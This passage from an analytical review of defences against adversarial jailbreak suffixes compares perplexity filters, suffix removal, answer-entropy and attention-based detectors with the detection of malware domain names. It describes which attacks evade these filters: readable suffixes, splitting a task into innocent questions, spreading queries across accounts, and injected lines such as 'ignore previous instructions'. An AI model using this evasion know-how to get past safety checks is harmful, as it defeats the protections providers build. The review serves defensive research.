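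Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that attackers may try to avoid shifting the entropy, but they did not test any attack adapted to the running total. The n-gram filter of Boreiko and colleagues stopped almost all gibberish attacks until the attackers adapted to it, so results against older attacks may not hold for newer ones.

### Deciding which prompts get a closer look

With false alarm rates this high, the running total is better suited to choosing prompts for a second check. Alshaalan and Rodrigues combined it with Llama Guard, a language model from Meta that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard took about half a second per prompt, whereas the running total uses probabilities that the main model computes anyway.

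The test stream had 17,297 prompts, of which 724 carried an optimised suffix. The system sent only prompts with a high enough running total to Llama Guard and accepted the rest. At the threshold with the best F1 score, this cut calls to the first version of Llama Guard by 22% and calls to the second by 17%.

A stricter threshold gave almost the same F1 scores and saved 42% and 34% of the calls. The best windowed filters saved 18% and 14% under the same rule. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose these thresholds after seeing results on the same stream, so savings on new traffic may be smaller.

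The F1 score obscures the drop in detection. With the first version of Llama Guard and the stricter threshold, the detection rate fell from 85% to 82%, so the system missed roughly 20 more attacks. In return, it raised about 45 fewer false alarms and made 7,301 fewer calls, which saved about 67 minutes of computing time.

The arrangement also has a gap that the test could not reveal, because every attack in the stream had a suffix. Harmful requests in plain language and handwritten jailbreaks may not raise the running total, so many would bypass Llama Guard and the main model would have to refuse them without help. An operator who uses Llama Guard against all kinds of harmful prompts would need another way to select these for checking.

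### Removing the suffix

Khachaturov and Mullins, in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, try to delete the suffix and let the model answer what remains. One small model splits the prompt into roughly sentence-length pieces, and a second labels each piece as normal or part of a suffix. If a piece labelled as suffix stands between two normal ones, the program treats the label as a mistake and keeps the piece. It deletes all other pieces labelled as suffix. If the remaining request is harmful, the main model should refuse it as usual.

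They attached about 419,000 optimised suffixes to ordinary instructions and trained the second model on about 70% of these prompts. It reached an F1 score of 98.4% on new combinations of the same kind. They then measured how often attacks succeeded with and without the filter. The attacker had 20 suffixes for each harmful request and succeeded if any of them worked.

| Model | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, with filter |
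|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, first suffix generator | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, improved generator | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4, improved generator | 18.4% | 3.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, the filter reduces attack success to below 4%, but this is not true for GPT-3.5. In one of the failures, the filter removed the gibberish but left two ordinary English words from the suffix, and those were enough to make GPT-3.5 comply. Khachaturov and Mullins blame the model's weak safety training. The case also shows that readable fragments can affect a model, at least a weak one.

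The filter did little harm to normal use. On five standard tests of language and reasoning, changes in the models' scores ranged from −5.1% to +0.8%, with the largest losses on tests of everyday reasoning. The filter deleted 2.9% of the attack prompts entirely, including the request.

Khachaturov and Mullins also tried two kinds of attack designed to pass perplexity filters, with 50 prompts for each. On GPT-3.5, the attacks succeeded 80% and 78% of the time without the suffix remover, and 18% and 16% with it. On GPT-4, both success rates fell from 2% to zero. Neither attack was designed to evade the suffix remover, so these results don't test it against an adaptive attacker.

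It also doesn't test readable suffixes, because the training suffixes came from searches that mostly produce gibberish, and the normal examples were well-formed instructions. A readable suffix would resemble the normal examples more closely, so the second model might well keep it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues's collection of attacks would be a suitable test.

### The first words of the answer

*Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues, 2026) describes SENTRY, a detector that examines the model's answer instead of the prompt, so the attack doesn't have to look unusual. It is based on the expectation that a model's predictions are fairly certain when it answers a harmless question or refuses a harmful one, but less certain when a jailbreak makes it give an answer it was trained to avoid.

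SENTRY needs only the first ten tokens of the answer. It weights the surprise of each generated token, −log p, by the token's importance. A separate model measures importance by comparing the sentence with and without the token, and a token gets a high weight if removing it changes the meaning a lot. The weights add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of surprise.

Suppose nine tokens each have a surprise of 0.1 nats and a tenth has 4 nats. The plain average is 0.49 nats. If the surprising token carries half of the total weight, the score rises to 2.05 nats. If it is a filler word with a weight of 0.02, the score falls to 0.18 nats. The weighting is meant to keep an unusual filler word from looking like an attack.

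Rubenbauer and colleagues tested SENTRY on several open models, including versions of Llama, Vicuna, Falcon and Mistral. They first used 50 harmless requests, 50 plain harmful requests and 50 jailbreaks, then 200 more of each. The jailbreaks scored clearly higher than the other two groups, and they consider this difference large enough to detect jailbreaks with a simple threshold. The method has less to detect on models without safety training, because these have not learned to avoid harmful answers.

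The jailbreaks in these tests asked the model to play a character or mixed extra words into the request. None were optimised suffixes, so it is still unclear whether an answer obtained with a readable suffix also begins with unusual uncertainty. The attacks came from an existing collection of techniques and were not designed against SENTRY. Rubenbauer and colleagues list adaptive attackers as one of SENTRY's current limitations.

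## How far the limits found for domain names carry over to prompts

Filters that judge domain names by spelling fail on names built from words, and perplexity filters fail on readable attack text. But domain names and prompt suffixes serve different purposes, so a result about one may not hold for the other. Whether it does also depends on how many strings the defender can compare, what other evidence exists, and how much text there is to examine.

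### What the string has to do

A generated domain name only has to be unregistered and computable by both the malware and its author, and joined words meet these conditions about as well as random letters. When the scammers behind the Gravity Falls names switched to words, detectors that had caught most of the old names missed nearly all the new ones. The links worked as well as before.

A suffix has to change what a model does next. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) traces how the suffixes from Zou and colleagues' search do this. A chatbot's software inserts a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the answer. The model carries information from the prompt to these tokens through attention, the mechanism that lets one token's representation draw on earlier ones. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to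 the fixed tokens in 1,000 successful attacks, nearly all the attacks failed. Copying the attention outputs at these tokens from successful attacks into failed ones with the same request made most of the failed attacks succeed.

These adversarial suffixes work by controlling what reaches a few positions. That is a much narrower requirement than having to be unregistered, as a malware domain name must, so a filter that rules out some possible strings can make the prompt attack harder.

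### The price of passing a filter

Boreiko and colleagues measured that computation on Llama 2 7B. They used their strongest attack on 50 harmful requests and set each filter to pass 99.9% of normal text. The last column shows how long the computation would take at 10¹⁴ operations per second, a rate that a single data-centre graphics processor can reach.

| Filter the attacker has to pass | Attack success | Median computation (operations) | Time |
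|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 6 minutes |
| Table of token pairs | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 minutes |
| Llama 2's own perplexity, in windows | 62% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 39 minutes |

Each filter reduced the number of successful attacks from 45 to 31 out of 50. The filter based on the model's own perplexity also made an attack take about seven times as long, but 39 minutes on one processor will not deter many attackers.

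Llama 2 7B is also the model on which filtering helped most. In a larger test of the token-pair filter, with 300 requests and ten models, the attack's success rate fell from 82% to 63% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 97% to 96% on the newer Llama 3.1 8B. The large effect of a stricter threshold described earlier was also measured on Llama 2 7B. Boreiko and colleagues took attacks built for thresholds of varying strictness and tried them on other models, including GPT models. The success rate stayed high on most of these models at every threshold.

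Text can pass a filter based on token pairs without reading like prose, so these figures may understate how much harder an attack becomes when its text must be readable. Boreiko and colleagues also tested three methods designed to produce fluent text. The filter hardly affected them, but even without it they succeeded only 10% to 22% of the time on average, compared with 89% for the strongest attack. Some of this gap may reflect the quality of the methods rather than the difficulty of making attacks readable.

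A test on newer commercial models produced a different ranking. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, counted how many of 50 harmful biology questions a model answered correctly under attack. On five of seven models, PAIR, one of the three fluent methods, did at least as well as the token-by-token search behind Boreiko and colleagues' strongest attack. It scored 64.7% against 42.0% on GPT-4o, and 13.3% against 1.3% on GPT-5. Each attack could query the model only twelve times per question, which puts a token-by-token search at a disadvantage, but the results still show that readable text isn't always the weaker choice.

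The domain result therefore suggests that attackers can get past the filter, but it understates what they give up to do so. A DGA gives up almost nothing by building domain names from words. To pass the token-pair filter, the strongest prompt attack gave up between almost none and about a third of its successes, depending on the model.

### One suffix or a batch of names

A defender can usually compare many names from one infected machine. In *From Throw-Away Traffic to Bots*, Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues tested how much this helps Pleiades, their system for detecting malware from failed domain lookups. Its classifier assigns a group of failed names from one machine to a malware family or labels the group normal. With groups of five names, it correctly identified 95% to 99% of the groups from each of four families but misclassified 4% of normal groups as malware. With groups of ten,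 it identified at least 99% and misclassified 1%.

A separate part of Pleiades classifies single names, because it must find the one successful lookup that leads to the attacker's server. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 16% to 100% of the names, depending on the family. The two tests used different families and different models, so group size doesn't explain the whole difference. Testing names in a batch helps even more with word-based families, because the repetition shows that the words come from a short list.

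Somebody who wants one harmful answer may send only one prompt. The filter then has only one readable suffix to test, much as a domain filter might have only darkhope.net, so the limit found for domain names carries over to prompts in this case.

Attackers do have a reason to reuse suffixes, since one optimised for a single request can work on others. Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 such suffixes for the small model Gemma 2 2B and tried them on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. If the same 20 unrelated tokens appeared in prompts from several accounts, a provider would have little doubt that they were part of an attack.

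But perplexity filters already catch that kind of suffix. A repeated readable suffix would be harder to spot, because harmless prompts also share long passages, for example when an app adds the same instructions to every request. Looking for repeated text is therefore least useful against readable suffixes, which are the ones perplexity filters miss.

No published study seems to measure how often optimised suffixes recur in real traffic. The closest evidence concerns instructions hidden in web pages for AI systems to follow. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources and confirmed 15,387 such instructions. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of them, and one appeared on 1,018 hosts.

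This is weak evidence about suffixes. The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so they could not find gibberish and probably missed unusual wording, which would make reuse look more common than it is. They considered using perplexity but judged that it would take too much computation for so many pages. Much of the repetition also came from site operators putting the same line on many of their own pages.

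### Comparing prompts across accounts

A provider can also look for the search that produces a suffix. An attacker who runs the search on the provider's model sends many nearly identical prompts, much as malware using a DGA makes many failed lookups. Researchers have studied this mostly for image classifiers, where an attacker makes small changes to a picture until the classifier mislabels it. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that Blacklight, a defence that compares each query with earlier ones, reduced the success of some leading attacks to 0%.

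The comparison can also flag harmless queries that resemble each other, such as stills from a security camera, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026). If the comparison covers only one account at a time, an attacker can spread the queries over several. It also cannot detect an attack prepared entirely offline, as *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) points out. Zou and colleagues built their suffixes on open models and then used them on commercial ones, so a provider would have seen only the finished text. Similarly, an attacker who registers every domain name in advance causes no failed lookups.

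Following one user over time can help even when their prompts share no text. Brown and colleagues studied attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. Their detector scores each of a user's prompts, keeps the 30 most suspicious, and has a language model judge them together. This raised the AUROC from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a version of Llama Guard trained on such attacks. Attackers could still cause many more false alarms by mixing in harmless questions, and the method works only if the provider can connect all the prompts to one person.

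Providers already compare prompts across accounts for other purposes. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude and train their own models on the answers. One typical prompt, which asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, was harmless by itself but became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Domain names generated from a wordlist also look normal individually and become suspicious when seen as a batch.

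However, these companies needed many exchanges, almost 700 per account on average, and someone looking for a single answer would not. Accounts also don't reliably show who is using them. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' prompts with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks, so their prompts appeared under the victim's account.

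A provider that recognises an attack afterwards can sometimes train a filter from that single example. Peng, Michael and colleagues (*Rapid Response*, 2024) started with one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model wrote about 1,000 variations on each example, and the researchers trained an input filter on them. The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks of the same kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 for modified versions. This resembles training a domain classifier on a known wordlist, which also works well until the list changes. None of the six kinds was an optimised suffix, and an attacker who can compute a new suffix in under an hour doesn't have to reuse or modify an old one.

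### Evidence outside the text

When spelling stopped being informative, DNS defenders could turn to other signals, such as registration records, failed lookups and the popularity of a name. According to Pereira and colleagues, *Popularity-Based Detection of Domain Generation Algorithms* looks for sudden rises and falls in how often a network requests a name. *Kindred Domains*, by Thomas and Mohaisen, groups names by the sets of infected machines that look them up. Mohaisen uses lookups that arrive before the attacker has registered the name, perhaps because some infected machines have the wrong time. This detector was 99% accurate and could identify names more than 48 hours before their registration.

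Switching from letters to words affects none of these signals. The main obstacle is access to the data, which can be expensive and which privacy rules may make unavailable.

For prompts, *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences, divides detectors into those that examine the prompt, the model's internal state and the answer. Ben-Tov and colleagues provide an internal measure aimed at suffixes. Let y be the attention output at the last position before the answer, which is a list of numbers, and let yₛ be the part of it that comes from the suffix. The suffix's dominance is

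D = (yₛ · y) / (y · y)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If y is (3, 4) and the suffix contributes (3, 2), its dominance is 17/25, or 0.68. The rest of the prompt contributes (0, 2), so its dominance is 0.32. Averaged over the upper half of the model's layers, optimised suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other text in the same place, such as random words, historical facts and formatting instructions. Suppressing this effect at least halved the success of the attacks and did little harm to normal use.

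The comparison texts also included handwritten jailbreaks, which are readable and sometimes work, and their dominance was not unusual. A readable suffix might therefore work without unusual dominance, and Ben-Tov and colleagues studied only a search that produces gibberish. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that detectors that read other signals from a model's internal state are accurate, but that a detector tied to one layer is unreliable because the most informative layers differ between models and even between prompts.

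Another, more basic difference from DNS is that an attacker can try to control the signal through the prompt. A domain's registration date stays the same whatever spelling the attacker chooses, but a model's internal state is computed from the prompt. Boreiko and colleagues note that detectors of this kind remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

The closest counterpart to a registration record is probably information about the account. Anthropic traced the fraudulent accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods and the timing of requests, none of which depend on the wording of a prompt. The model's answer does depend on the prompt, but it is useful because the attacker gains nothing unless it contains the harmful material, which limits how far they can disguise it. Defenders can therefore look beyond the prompt, as DNS defenders look beyond the domain name, but attackers can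 influence much of this evidence more easily than they can the DNS evidence.

### Room for evidence and room to hide

Longer strings give a filter more to measure. The malware Zeus.v3 generated names of 33 to 45 letters and digits, and the part of Pleiades that checks single names caught 99.9% of them at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. An eight-letter name built from words gives a filter far less to measure, and the attacker doesn't need to make it longer.

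A suffix may have to be longer to work, which makes it easier to detect. Suppose the tokens of a readable suffix are on average 1 nat more surprising than normal text, with a standard deviation of 3 nats per token. Over 20 tokens, the excess adds up to 20 nats, while chance variation is typically about 13 nats. Over 80 tokens, the excess is 80 nats and the variation about 27. The excess is then three times the typical variation instead of one and a half times, so a difference too small to detect in any single token becomes detectable. This is why the running total of Alshaalan and Rodrigues can find some suffixes that whole-prompt perplexity misses. A two-word domain name is too short for the excess to build up in this way.

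Long prompts are also more likely to cause false alarms. If each 10-token window has a 0.1% chance of triggering the filter, and the windows are independent, a normal prompt of 1,000 tokens will trigger it 9.5% of the time. To keep the rate at 0.1% per prompt, the defender would have to reduce the rate per window to about 0.001%, and the stricter threshold would miss more suffixes.

Most importantly, an attacker who can use thousands of tokens doesn't need a suffix. Handwritten jailbreaks use the space for a story, and the attackers in Brown and colleagues' tests spread a task over several ordinary questions. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the harmful questions correctly when asked directly, 18.7% with the best jailbreak, and 50.6% when the questions were split up. Such prompts contain no improbable text for a perplexity filter to detect. The domain result is too pessimistic about detecting a readable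 suffix within a prompt, but it also doesn't show how many other options the attacker has.

### Is a wordlist the wrong precedent?

One could object that domain names and prompt suffixes are only superficially alike. A domain name is just a label, and dutykind could have belonged to a harmless website, so there may be nothing in the name for a filter to find. A suffix causes the harm itself, so however natural it looks, it has to affect the model in a way that most text does not, and a good enough detector should be able to pick up that effect. The defender can also train the model to resist attacks. DeepMind's training of Gemini 2.5 stopped most unreadable attack text, whereas no change to a DNS server would make dutykind useless as a meeting point on networks that don't block it.

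This is a good reason to keep trying to detect suffixes, but it doesn't justify relying on perplexity, because perplexity measures how expected a text is and the objection concerns what the text does. In the Gemini tests, the perplexity filter caught none of the readable attack text in emails, and readable text still often worked after the training. The task is easier for planted instructions than for suffixes, but the filter's failure to detect fluent text doesn't depend on the task. The effect on the model may also come from the text's meaning. A persuasive story can change a model's answer this way, and so can the harmless stories that people put in prompts.

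The objection is stronger on the burden that a filter places on attackers, since passing it does lose them some successes. But that burden may shrink as attackers automate the work. Anthropic's report on misuse describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden of this contest onto the defenders. The case concerns malware, not suffixes, but a suffix search already runs without human labour, and the extra half hour in Boreiko and colleagues' test was computing time.
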